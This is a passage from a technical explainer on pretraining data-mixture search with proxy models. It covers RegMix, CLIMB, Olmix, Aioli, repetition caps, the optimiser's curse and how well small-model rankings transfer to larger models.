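RegMix spreads its runs over all kinds of mixtures, so much of the surrogate's accuracy goes into telling bad mixtures apart. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, divide the runs into rounds:

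- In the first round, they train 64 proxies on random mixtures and fit a LightGBM surrogate.
- They rank the untried mixtures by predicted score, choose 32 at random from near the top, train proxies on those, and refit the surrogate to all 96 results.
- They do the same with 16 more mixtures and take the one with the best prediction.

RegMix corresponds to a single round. Choosing at random from near the top, instead of taking the top 32, keeps the search from narrowing too early to a region that ranks highly only because the surrogate is inaccurate.

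CLIMB also creates its own domains, since web text has no natural divisions. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the documents into 1,000 groups. CLIMB then uses classifiers to remove low-quality groups and merges similar ones until about 20 remain.

Diao and colleagues tested the mixtures in continued training, using 40 billion more tokens to train models already trained on 10 trillion. With 350-million-parameter proxies and a 1-billion-parameter target, CLIMB's mixture averaged 60.4% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for RegMix, 59.2% for DoReMi and 57.9% for a random mixture. The search had optimised accuracy on validation questions from three of the six benchmarks, but scores on the other three also improved.

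The evidence for dividing the runs into rounds is weaker. With the same total of 112 runs, the score was 60.1% with two rounds, 60.4% with three and 60.1% with four. These gaps are about as large as the variation of 0.2 to 0.3 points that Liu and colleagues saw between repeated runs in their own tests. Doubling the number of runs had a clearer effect, raising the score to 61.1%.

Each mixture that Diao and colleagues chose suits only the stage of training it was chosen for. In the mixture for continued training, a few clusters of data had most of the weight. When they searched again for a mixture to train a model from scratch, the weights were more even. They explain this by saying that a new model needs broader coverage.

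### Limits on repetition

None of these searches limits how often the target model sees the same documents. If domain j holds Nⱼ tokens, a run of R tokens goes through it pⱼ × R / Nⱼ times. A repetition cap of k passes therefore means that

pⱼ ≤ k × Nⱼ / R

Chen and colleagues mostly set k to 4, and they cite earlier work which found that up to four passes do almost no harm.

Suppose the developer in the two-domain example has 5 billion tokens of code and plans a run of 100 billion. Code can then make up at most 4 × 5 / 100 = 20% of the mixture. The average falls as code rises from zero to 43.6%, so the best permitted choice is 20% code and 80% web text, with an average of 1.160. The cap raises the lowest achievable average by 0.025, about 12 times the increase from using an even split instead of the exact optimum. Finding a few billion more tokens of good code would therefore help more here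 than refining the surrogate.

If the developer ignored the cap and used 43.6% code, the run would go through the code almost nine times and wouldn't reach the predicted 1.135. A proxy trained on 3 billion tokens needs only 1.3 billion tokens of code for the same share and repeats none of it, so the formulas describe the effect of code that isn't repeated. The cap also falls as the run grows. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, the same pool could supply only 2% of the mixture.

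For example, RegMix's mixture gives 6.4% to Ubuntu IRC, a set of chat logs with about 3 billion tokens (at four bytes per token). At that share, each proxy would need 64 million tokens from the logs, but a run of 1 trillion tokens would go through them more than 20 times. Liu and colleagues list the assumption of unlimited data as a limitation of their method.

A developer can apply the cap to the swarm (so that no proxy trains on a mixture that violates it), to the final search, or to both. Chen and colleagues tried all three options with k = 4 on web text divided into 24 topics, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each resulting mixture.

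| Where the cap applies | Most passes through any domain | Average BPB |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm only | 5 | 0.7747 |
| Final search only | 4 | 0.7647 |
| Both | 4 | 0.7855 |

Capping only the swarm doesn't guarantee a permitted mixture, because the surrogate can extrapolate beyond the mixtures it was fitted to. Capping both the swarm and the search gave the worst score. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a capped swarm covering too little of the space of mixtures. A mixture with far too much code can't be chosen, but the score of a proxy trained on it still helps to estimate code's effect. The first row supports this explanation, since its search could exceed the cap and still did worse than the one with an uncapped swarm.

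They also varied the cap, k. As they relaxed it from two passes to no limit, the share of software-development pages rose steadily and that of literature fell. Literature therefore had a large share under a tight cap mostly because more useful text had run out.

### OlmixBase and the data for Olmo 3

OlmixBase combines the log-linear formula with a repetition cap. For m domains, the algorithm works as follows:

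- Draw at least 3(m + 1) mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the natural mixture, in which each domain's share is proportional to its size.
- Train a 30-million-parameter proxy on 3 billion tokens of each mixture and measure its BPB on every task.
- For each task i, fit BPBᵢ = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ).
- Choose the mixture that minimises the average predicted BPB plus a penalty for distance from the natural mixture, with every share under its cap.

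The formula leaves out Ye and colleagues' bᵢ, which is redundant. Because the shares add up to one, adding the same number to every Aᵢⱼ multiplies the exponential by a constant, just as bᵢ does. Each task then has m + 1 unknowns, so a unique fit needs at least m + 1 runs. Chen and colleagues tried one to five times this minimum with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains, and found almost no improvement beyond three times. The number of runs needed therefore grows linearly with the number of domains. At three times the minimum, 64 domains need 195 runs.

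The penalty is 0.05 × the sum of pⱼ × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ), where qⱼ is domain j's natural share. It is zero for the natural mixture and grows as the choice moves away from it. If the developer in the example has 95 billion tokens of web text, the natural mixture is 95% web. Without a cap, the penalty would move the choice from 56% web text to 68%. The new mixture would need less repetition, and its predicted average would be only 0.007 higher because the prediction is nearly flat around its minimum. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, mixtures chosen with the penalty produced better 1-billion-parameter models than those at the exact predicted minimum.

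The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a slightly different version. The team trained about five proxies per domain, used a guided search instead of an exact solver, and allowed roughly four to seven passes through a domain. The table shows how this method drew the roughly 6 trillion tokens the team needed from a pool of 9.3 trillion. The last column is the number of tokens in the mixture divided by the number in the pool.

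| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mixture | Share | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14T | 4.51T | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972B | 805B | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 137B | 409B | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1B | 152B | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4B | 50.8B | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69B | 2.51B | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Under the cap, the mathematical pages could have made up at most 2.3% of the mixture with four passes and 4.0% with seven, however much they helped the proxy models.

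Developers keep adding and revising data, and each change would normally require a new swarm. The Olmo team therefore froze the proportions among unchanged domains and treated them as one combined domain, so that a new swarm had to cover only that domain and the changed ones. Chen and colleagues tested this over five updates that ended with 64 domains. Freezing the proportions took 216 proxy runs instead of 832 and improved average BPB over the natural mixture by 11.6%, compared with 12.2% for starting again each time. When data is scarce, the first frozen domain to reach its cap stops the whole combined domain from growing, even if the others have plenty of text left.

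## Whether the search finds the best mixture at its own scale

A developer can test the first premise without training a large model. They search for a mixture at one model size, train another model of that size on the result, and compare it with a model trained on a mixture chosen without a search. The simplest such mixture is equal shares, in which each of m domains supplies 1/m of the tokens.

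In *Aioli*, Chen and colleagues compared DoReMi, DoGE, Ye and colleagues' exponential mixing law, and Skill-It (a 2023 method that adjusts the mixture during training) with a mixture that gives each data source an equal share. Each of the four methods failed to beat equal shares on at least one of the six datasets.

### One formula behind four methods

The study first puts the methods in common terms. Divide training into rounds, and let pⱼ be the share of domain j in the current round. A linear law for the loss on domain i is

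next lossᵢ = current lossᵢ − (Aᵢ₁p₁ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ)

Aᵢⱼ is the amount by which a round spent wholly on domain j would lower the loss on domain i. A developer who wants a low average loss cares about domain j's total effect, A₁ⱼ + … + Aₘⱼ. Putting this total in the exponent of the update described for DoReMi and DoGE lowers the predicted average loss. Skill-It's update has the same form, so each of the three methods amounts to a particular guess at Aᵢⱼ. The exponential law applies to the whole run rather than a single round, and the developer fits its coefficients to finished runs.

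| Method | Source of the numbers Aᵢⱼ | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-It | Relative fall in loss on i when a model trains on j alone, times the current loss on i | one per domain |
| DoReMi | Excess loss on i if i = j, and zero for every other pair | 2 |
| DoGE | Inner product of the gradients on i and j | 1 |
| Exponential law | Fit to finished runs | at least m + 1 |

### Six comparisons with equal shares

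Chen and colleagues trained models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of the seven SlimPajama domains. Each search could use up to ten extra runs, all as long as the final one. They added a grid search, which trains on ten mixtures and keeps the one with the lowest average validation loss, and their own method, Aioli. The table gives each method's average test perplexity minus that of equal shares, so negative numbers are improvements. (C4 is a cleaned collection of web pages.)

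| Domains | Equal shares | Grid search | Exponential law | Skill-It | DoReMi | DoGE | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.53 | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.31 | +0.42 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 | 35.99 | −0.41 | −0.11 | +0.55 | +5.30 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.19 | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.73 | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.44 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.11 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.39 | +1.84 | −0.23 |
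| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.58 | +0.30 | +0.24 | −0.20 | +6.90 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| All seven | 26.43 | +0.49 | +1.64 | −0.18 | +0.70 | +0.95 | −0.24 |

DoReMi lost by the most, 6.9 points, in a setting where it gave 71% of the mixture to GitHub although the score counted GitHub, CommonCrawl and Wikipedia equally. The test is somewhat unfair to DoReMi, which is designed to minimize the worst excess loss instead of the average. But DoGE is designed to minimize the average, and it still lost in five of the six settings.

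Grid search lost twice even though it has no formula that could be wrong. Its ten mixtures of seven domains may not have included one as good as equal shares. The exponential law also had too few runs. With seven domains it has eight unknowns for each loss, and it would need 24 runs instead of ten under the rule that Chen's team later proposed in *Olmix*. Chen and colleagues expect both methods to do well eventually with a larger budget.

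The test also favours equal shares, because it scores a mixture by the plain average of the domain losses, which is what training on equal shares minimises. *TANDEM* (2026) proves that if each domain's training loss equals its validation loss, equal shares are a valid solution to the mixing problem, since changing the weights can't improve on a model that has reached that minimum. The proof treats training as complete, but real runs stop early, so other weights may do somewhat better. They have more room to improve on equal shares when a domain is so small that the model repeats its data, because the domain's training loss then falls below its validation loss.

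Equal shares lose their advantage when the goal is something other than average loss over the training domains. Chen and colleagues also trained on ArXiv, books and GitHub and tested on StackExchange. Every method they tried lowered perplexity by 4.0 to 7.6 points from the 39.6 obtained with equal shares. Most developers are closer to this situation, since they choose data to improve performance on tasks rather than average loss on their own sources.

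The runs were very short. At 16,384 tokens per step, the 5,000-step runs used 82 million tokens, or half a token per parameter. The seven-domain runs lasted 40,000 steps but still used only about four tokens per parameter. A repeat with 1.4-billion-parameter models covered two of the methods and two of the datasets. DoGE again did worse than equal shares, and Aioli again did better.

### The right form with the wrong numbers

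A mixing method could fail because its law has the wrong form or the wrong numbers. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues trained on many mixtures and fitted an exponential law and a linear law directly to the losses. The exponential law explained 99.1% of the variation on average and the linear law 94.7%, so both forms were good enough.

The methods' numbers were less accurate. For Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE, the team compared each method's total effects with the fitted ones. Methods with more accurate numbers improved more over a mixture with equal shares, although accuracy explained only about half of the variation in improvement.

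One fault is easy to see in the fitted numbers for ArXiv and StackExchange after 2,000 steps:

| | Training on ArXiv | Training on StackExchange |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ArXiv loss | 0.249 | 0.058 |
| Fall in StackExchange loss | 0.025 | 0.224 |
| Total effect | 0.274 | 0.282 |
| Total effect in a fit without cross-effects | 0.284 | 0.238 |

StackExchange should get the larger increase because training on it improves performance on ArXiv more than the reverse. A fit that leaves out these effects between domains ranks ArXiv above StackExchange, and DoReMi always leaves them out. The right order can also change during training. In a comparison of GitHub and C4, GitHub had the larger total effect after 2,000 steps (0.135 against 0.098), but C4 was slightly ahead after 4,000. Skill-It can miss such a change because it measures the effects between domains only once, before training.

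Aioli estimates Aᵢⱼ during the final run. In each of 20 rounds, it trains briefly on several mixtures, each weighted towards one domain, and records how every loss changes. It then solves for Aᵢⱼ, updates the shares and trains on them for the rest of the round. Aioli beat equal shares in all six settings, by an average of 0.27 perplexity points, or 0.8%.

That is a small gain. On the full set of seven domains, Aioli's average shares over the run were all between 14.0% and 14.4%, close to the equal share of 14.3%. Its consistency may come partly from staying near equal shares, which are a strong baseline.

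### Shares learned on shorter runs

Ten full-length runs take ten times the compute of the run they are meant to improve, so in a second experiment Chen and colleagues limited the whole search to half the steps of one final run. For the seven domains, grid search and the exponential law each got ten runs of 2,000 steps, DoReMi got two of 10,000, and DoGE got one of 20,000. The final models were the same size as before and trained for the full 40,000 steps.

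| Method | Perplexity after full-length search | Perplexity after short search |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (no search) | 26.43 | 26.43 |
| Skill-It | 26.24 | 26.73 |
| Grid search | 26.92 | 27.74 |
| DoReMi | 27.13 | 28.76 |
| DoGE | 27.38 | 32.30 |
| Exponential law | 28.07 | 37.70 |

Across all six datasets, these five methods beat equal shares in 17 of 30 cases after a full-length search and in 11 of 30 after a short one. But the short search helped DoReMi in its two worst settings, where more training had taken it further in the wrong direction. Its deficit fell from 6.9 points to 1.2 in one setting and from 5.3 to 1.8 in the other.

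A short run may make the estimates worse, or it may correctly identify a mixture that is best only early in training. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, so it bears on both the first and second premises. It is also an extreme case, because each run for the exponential law on the smaller datasets lasted 250 steps, about 4 million tokens.

Switching from the learned shares to Aioli partway through the run improved the result in 28 of the 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average. For the exponential law on seven domains, the switch lowered perplexity from 37.70 to 25.65. Most of that improvement came from dropping the learned mixture, because Aioli returns to roughly equal shares when it takes over, and equal shares for the whole run would have given 26.43.

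### Choosing a surrogate and minimising it

Swarm methods usually use more runs. For *Olmix*, Mayee Chen and colleagues trained 128 proxies on mixtures of 24 web topics and compared several surrogates on ten held-out mixtures.

The best surrogate depended on the size of the swarm. With 25 proxies, a sum of power laws called BiMix predicted best. With 75 or more, the log-linear formula did, and with 118 its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured scores. LightGBM needed more than 118 proxies for an adequate fit. The log-linear formula has 25 unknowns for 24 domains, so a swarm of 25 leaves no extra runs to average out noise, which probably explains why the formula did worse there. Swarm size may also explain why earlier papers disagree about the best surrogate. RegMix had enough proxies to fit LightGBM, with 512 for 17 domains, whereas Ye and colleagues had too few, with 20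 mixtures of seven domains.

The team also varied how many formulas they fitted, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each resulting mixture.

| Formulas fitted | Correlation on held-out mixtures | Average BPB at 1B |
|---|---|---|
| One for each of 52 tasks | 0.983 | 0.765 |
| One each for mathematics, code and question answering | 0.958 | 0.777 |
| One for the average of all tasks | 0.866 | 0.774 |

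Scores on single tasks are noisier than their average, but the sum of 52 formulas, each fitted to one task, can yield a blend by itself. A single log-linear formula fitted to the average yields one only when the repetition cap or the penalty for leaving the natural mixture forces it to. The three-formula version predicted better than the one-formula version but produced a slightly worse large model, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noise in the step from proxy to target.

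Where the swarm was centred made a bigger difference than either of these. Centring it on the natural mixture gave a BPB of 0.765, compared with 0.797 for a deliberately poor mixture.

Chen and colleagues searched for the best mixture in three ways. They computed the exact minimum of the summed formula, took the best of many random candidates, and added a penalty, weighted 0.01 or 0.05, that drew the solution back towards the natural mixture. Of the exact and penalised solutions, the exact one had the lowest predicted BPB and the one with the stronger penalty had the highest. But when they trained 1-billion-parameter models on all these mixtures, the stronger penalty gave the best model. The change of model size may explain part of this reversal, but errors in the fit alone could produce one like it.

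### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, explain that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, even if the estimate for each option is right on average.

Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least that of the truly best option, while its true value is at most that of the best option. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which is zero on average.

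If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the size of the effect depends only on the noise and the number of options. On average, the winner looks better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three options, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. Suppose a developer measures 100 equally good mixtures, and the noise in the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest measured loss will be about 0.025 below that mixture's true loss on average.

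When mixtures really differ, some of the gain is real. Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, work out how much. If the true values have a spread (standard deviation) of a and the noise is b, the real part of the winner's apparent lead is a²/(a² + b²). For 100 mixtures with a true spread of 0.01:

| Noise | Apparent gain over the average mixture | Real gain | Shortfall from the true best |
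|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

When spread and noise are equal, half of the predicted gain is real, as described under Goodhart's law. As the measurements get worse, the predicted gain in the table rises while the real gain falls. A developer who compares search methods by their predicted gain will therefore tend to favour the noisiest one.

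Picking the best of a million mixtures scored by a surrogate overestimates the winner less than picking the best of a million independent measurements would. The same fitted formula gives neighbouring mixtures similar errors, and Smith and Winkler show that positively correlated errors reduce the overestimate. It also shrinks when one option is clearly better, though less quickly than they first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of noise apart. In that case, the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

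Training a fresh proxy on the winning mixture is the protection against an inflated score that takes the least compute. The new score played no part in the selection, so it isn't inflated. It corrects the forecast of how well that mixture performs, but it doesn't change which mixture the search picked.

To improve the choice as well, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The adjustment has to be larger for some mixtures than for others, because marking down every prediction by the same proportion would leave the ranking unchanged. The penalty in *Olmix* does something similar. It is largest far from the natural mixture, where a swarm centred on that mixture has the fewest runs to support a prediction.

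Ben-Haim's objection to the Bayesian remedy, that the decision maker has to get the prior from somewhere, also applies here. The Olmo team found that 0.05 worked better than 0.01 by training 1-billion-parameter models, but 0.05 may not suit a developer with different domains.

### How much the errors cost

Surrogates fitted to large swarms predict well at the proxies' own size, as RegMix's results showed. In Mao and Du's re-analysis of those runs, LightGBM ranked 96% of pairs of new mixtures correctly, and a simpler formula with pairwise interactions ranked 89% correctly. *LinMix* (2026) fitted a linear formula to 1,024 proxies covering 288 domains, and the formula also predicted results for swarms of models two and three times larger. Those swarms reused the original mixtures, so this did not test the formula on new mixtures.

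Results like these arise partly because many random mixtures are so bad that almost any formula would rank them low, while the final choice is among good mixtures that are close together. When Chen and colleagues tested *Olmix* surrogates only on mixtures near the predicted optimum, the correlation was 0.75 for the swarm centred on the natural mixture.

Missing the best mixture also does less harm when mixtures near it have almost the same loss. The *Aioli* results for GitHub and C4 are a real case of the flat minimum in the earlier example with web text and code. The shares below are averages over one training run per method.

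| Method | GitHub share | Perplexity relative to equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 30% | −0.41 |
| DoGE | 35% | +0.18 |
| Exponential law | 46% | −0.11 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 0 |
| Skill-It | 58% | +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 86% | +5.30 |

Perplexity stayed within one point, or about 3%, for mixtures with 30% to 58% GitHub data. The differences within that range don't follow a smooth curve, so some of them are probably noise. DoReMi's mixture, with 86% GitHub data, was outside that range and raised perplexity by 15%.

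Even a poorly fitting law can lead to a good choice of mixture. For books and C4, the exponential law explained only 56% of the variation in loss, because the loss on books began to rise when books made up too much of the mixture, and a formula of that type cannot fall and then rise. Still, using the law led to a mixture with 17.6% books, close to the best share in a grid search, 20%. The rise occurred in mixtures with a high average loss, which the search would not have selected anyway.

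## How well small-model rankings predict large-model rankings

The second premise is that datasets keep their ranking as the model and the token budget grow. Testing this requires training both small and large models on the same set of datasets, because a single large model trained on the winning mixture doesn't show how the losing mixtures would have done at that size. These tests take a lot of compute, so there are few of them, and in most the large model has about 1 billion parameters.

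| Test | Proxy | Target | Datasets | Score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Domain2Vec* | 83M | 1.6B | 6 mixtures | loss on 20 texts | rank correlation 0.97 |
| Mao and Du | 1M, through a surrogate | 1B | 64 mixtures | loss on web text | rank correlation 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1M | 1B | many mixtures | BPB on 52 tasks | rank correlation 0.73 |
| Chen and colleagues | 30M | 1B | many mixtures | BPB on 52 tasks | rank correlation 0.90 |
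| Magnusson and colleagues | 150M | 1B | 25 recipes | accuracy on 10 tasks | 80% of pairs |

The last column mixes two measures, rank correlation and the share of pairs in the right order, which can be roughly converted into each other. If the scores at the two sizes jointly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means about 77% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.90 means about 86%. Having 80% of pairs in the right order corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.79.

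### Mixtures of the same sources

*Domain2Vec* tested six mixtures of C4 and Knowledge Pile, ranging from all C4 to all Knowledge Pile in steps of 20 percentage points. With six mixtures, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.943. If the reported correlation of 0.974 is an average over the 20 validation texts, the small and large models disagreed about one adjacent pair on roughly nine of them. Because the mixtures were 20 points apart, the result gives a developer little help in choosing between 40% and 45% of a source.

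Using the RegMix runs, Mao and Du fitted three surrogates to the 512 proxies of nominally 1 million parameters and compared their predictions with the measured losses of new mixtures at three model sizes. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Surrogate | 1M (256 mixtures) | 60M (256 mixtures) | 1B (64 mixtures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of shares | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.879 |
| Same, plus pairwise interactions | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.975 |
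| LightGBM | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.962 |

The 1M column reflects only the surrogate's error, because its test models are the same size as the proxies. The other columns also include the effect of scale. LightGBM ordered 96% of pairs correctly at 1M and 93% at 1B, so most of the ordering stayed the same despite a large increase in parameters and tokens.

The formula with pairwise interactions predicted better at 1B than at the size it was fitted to, perhaps only because the 64 large runs were less noisy or their mixtures were easier to tell apart. With so few runs, the 95% interval for LightGBM's correlation at 1B is 0.913 to 0.982, which overlaps the formula's interval. Mao and Du's intervals for the share of correct pairs are much narrower, but they are calculated as if the 2,016 pairs were independent, although all the pairs come from the same 64 runs.

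All of these correlations are for the loss on one kind of text, Pile-CC. Belenki and colleagues found that how small a proxy can be depends heavily on the choice of score. They trained models of 70, 150, 280 and 510 million parameters on the same 55 mixtures of SlimPajama's seven domains, and used the smaller models to predict how the mixtures would rank at 510 million parameters and 25 billion tokens. Every proxy size predicted this ranking well when the score was the loss on CommonCrawl.

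A harder test required the right order on three averages at once: the loss on the training domains, the loss on question-answering and reading tasks, and the loss on both together. The 70-million-parameter proxies were now substantially less accurate, and so were proxies trained for fewer than 6,000 steps (about 3 billion tokens). RegMix therefore probably succeeded with tiny proxies partly because it used an easy score.

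### How small a proxy can be

For *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues compared proxies of 1, 15, 30 and 60 million parameters, each trained on 100 tokens per parameter, with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures of 24 web topics. They scored each model by its average bits per byte on 52 tasks. The rank correlation with the large models was about 0.73 for the 1-million-parameter proxies and about 0.89 or more for the three larger sizes. The team chose the 30-million-parameter proxies, which had a correlation of 0.896.

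RegMix recommends proxies of 1 million parameters, but they have closer to 15 million counting the embedding table, so its recommendation contradicts this less than it seems to.

The *Olmix* parameter count includes the embedding table, which makes up nearly all of its smallest proxy. That model has a width of 16, meaning it represents each token with 16 numbers, so the table for its 100,352-token vocabulary takes up 1.6 million parameters. Its four layers have about 12,000 parameters in total, by the usual estimate of 12 × width² per layer. The 15-million-parameter proxy has a width of 128 and eight layers, which gives it about 1.6 million parameters outside the table, not far from RegMix's 1 million. The smallest useful proxies in the two papers are therefore roughly the same size when their parameters are counted the same way.

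The same problem affects Belenki and colleagues' sizes. Their vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so the 70-million-parameter proxy has only 2.6 million parameters outside its embeddings, and the 280-million-parameter proxy has 85 million. By this count, the proxy that failed their harder test is about as large as the one the Olmo team chose. The tests used different scores, so the results don't conflict, but neither gives a minimum proxy size that works for every purpose.

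Training settings also affect the agreement: Wang and colleagues raised it from below 0.75 to above 0.92 by lowering the proxies' learning rate.

### DataDecide's 25 recipes

Magnusson and colleagues' DataDecide compares 25 data recipes that differ in their sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing proportions. Some are well-known public datasets, such as C4 and Dolma. Others are variants, such as Dolma without its code or without Reddit, a web corpus filtered at several thresholds, and blends of two datasets in different proportions.

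The team trained models on each of the 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds that determined the initial parameters and the order of the data. Training these 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors. Each run was planned to use 100 tokens per parameter. All three runs at 1 billion parameters reached that length, but at smaller sizes the second and third runs stopped early. The target ranking ordered the recipes by their average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks over the three 1-billion-parameter runs.

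The 150-million-parameter models ranked about 80% of pairs correctly, and each took about 2% of the compute of one target run. Decision accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of the same size requires several times as much compute. A partly trained larger model predicted about as well as a fully trained smaller one that had used the same amount of compute.

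The compute needed to predict rankings varies widely across the benchmarks in the average. The ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, could be predicted with about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. HellaSwag needed far more compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained models of the target size gave useful predictions.

### Extrapolating from several sizes

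A ranking at a single size can't foresee that one recipe will overtake another as models grow. A scaling law, a formula fitted to results at several sizes and extended to a larger one, could in principle do so. The main version that Magnusson and colleagues tested has two steps. For each recipe, it first predicts the loss L on a task from the compute C, and then the accuracy from the loss:

L = A/C^α + E

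accuracy = a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The developer fits the coefficients A, α, E, a, k, L₀ and b to the smaller runs, then chooses the recipe with the highest predicted accuracy at the target's compute. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach with different numbers of coefficients and different sets of model sizes. At best, these versions matched the decision accuracy of a single-size ranking that used the same compute.

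The recipes' accuracy curves crossed often, so their order may not stay fixed, but Magnusson and colleagues could not easily separate real crossings from noise. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as two percentage points for some recipes on most tasks.

Noise alone can make small proxies rank recipes incorrectly. Suppose that one recipe is better than another by exactly one point at every model size, so their true curves never cross. If the noise in each proxy's accuracy has a standard deviation of one point, comparing one run of each recipe will identify the better one 76% of the time. This falls to 64% with a true gap of half a point and rises to 92% with a gap of two points. An overall decision accuracy of 80% is therefore compatible with almost no real crossings, or with quite a few if the gaps between most recipes are large.

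A developer can reduce ranking errors caused by noise by repeating the proxy runs or choosing a less noisy score. But if the true ranking of the recipes differs between small and large models, repeating the small runs only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

A better score appears to help. Magnusson and colleagues had more success on several tasks when they used the probability that a small model assigns to the correct answer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reuses the DataDecide models but scores them on step-by-step solutions written by a much larger model. The score is the share of tokens in these solutions that are among the small model's five most likely next tokens, with common tokens counting for more.

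With this score, proxies of only 4 million parameters put more than 85% of recipe pairs in the right order, using about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute. The score was the best of 80 candidates on the same 25 recipes, so the optimiser's curse probably inflates this figure somewhat. Still, the proxies could not have done this well if most of the recipes changed places in the ranking between 4 million and 1 billion parameters.

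### A high correlation with the wrong winner

Even a very good ranking can fail at the one place where the developer uses it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Mixture | Proxy BPB | Proxy rank | Target BPB | Target rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.100 | 1 | 0.772 | 2 |
| B | 1.104 | 2 | 0.765 | 1 |
| C | 1.130 | 3 | 0.790 | 3 |
| D | 1.170 | 4 | 0.815 | 4 |
| E | 1.240 | 5 | 0.860 | 5 |

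Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, and the rank correlation is 0.90. The Pearson correlation between the two columns of BPB scores is above 0.99. But a developer who follows the proxy ranking will train on A, even though B is better. If D and E had changed places instead, the rank correlation would still have been 0.90, but the developer would have chosen correctly.

Including poor mixtures raises the rank correlation between the two sizes without making the proxy any better at ranking the best mixtures. If the developer adds ten mixtures that are worse than E and keep the same order at both sizes, the correlation rises to 0.996, but the proxy still picks A, even though B is better at the large size. For A and B alone, the correlation is −1. Correlations measured on random mixtures are inflated in the same way, because many of those mixtures are poor.

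The error does little harm here. A has a regret of 0.007, while a mixture picked at random from the five would have an average regret of 0.035, so the developer gets 80% of the gain available over a random choice. Training both A and B at target size would capture the rest, but would double the compute needed for the final run.

Experiments on a later stage of training show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of dividing a fixed number of annotated examples between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate sample answers, and reinforcement learning trains it on preferences or rewards. The best split for a small model was not consistently the best for a larger one. Splits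 that scored within a few per cent of the small model's best were much more likely to come within the same margin of the larger model's best.

Part of that improvement comes from the width of the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, the acceptable splits covered 55% to 75% of the range on most tasks, so two models' acceptable ranges were almost certain to overlap. For pretraining, too, a claim that near-optimal mixtures transfer means little unless the tolerance is small compared with the differences between the candidates.

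### Targets above 1 billion parameters

Tests with larger target models usually compare the chosen mixture with one or two baselines. They can show that the mixture improved on those baselines, but not that the proxies ranked the alternatives correctly.

Belenki and colleagues applied this approach to models of up to 10 billion parameters. They trained 25 proxies of 280 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, seven on a single domain each and the rest on mixtures. To predict the loss for a new mixture, the method first averages the probabilities that the seven single-domain models give each token, weighting each model by its domain's share of the mixture. If the web model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the code model gives it 0.6, the estimate for an even mixture of the two is 0.4. A regression then takes the loss computed from these averages as an extra input.

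This input raised the rank correlation between a linear regression's predicted and actual scores from 0.65 to 0.95. The test used 48 new mixtures at the proxies' own size, and the score was the average loss over training domains and tasks.

The team used the regression to choose a mixture for 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The chosen mixture averaged 38.3% accuracy on ten tasks not used in the search, compared with 37.0% for SlimPajama's natural proportions, 36.4% for DoReMi's published weights and 35.9% for equal shares. At 10 billion parameters, the team compared the mixture only with the natural proportions. It again scored higher on the ten tasks, and also on two harder tests, with 26.5% against 25.6% on MMLU and 4.2% against 2.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both MMLU scores are barely above guessing, so the ten tasks are better evidence.

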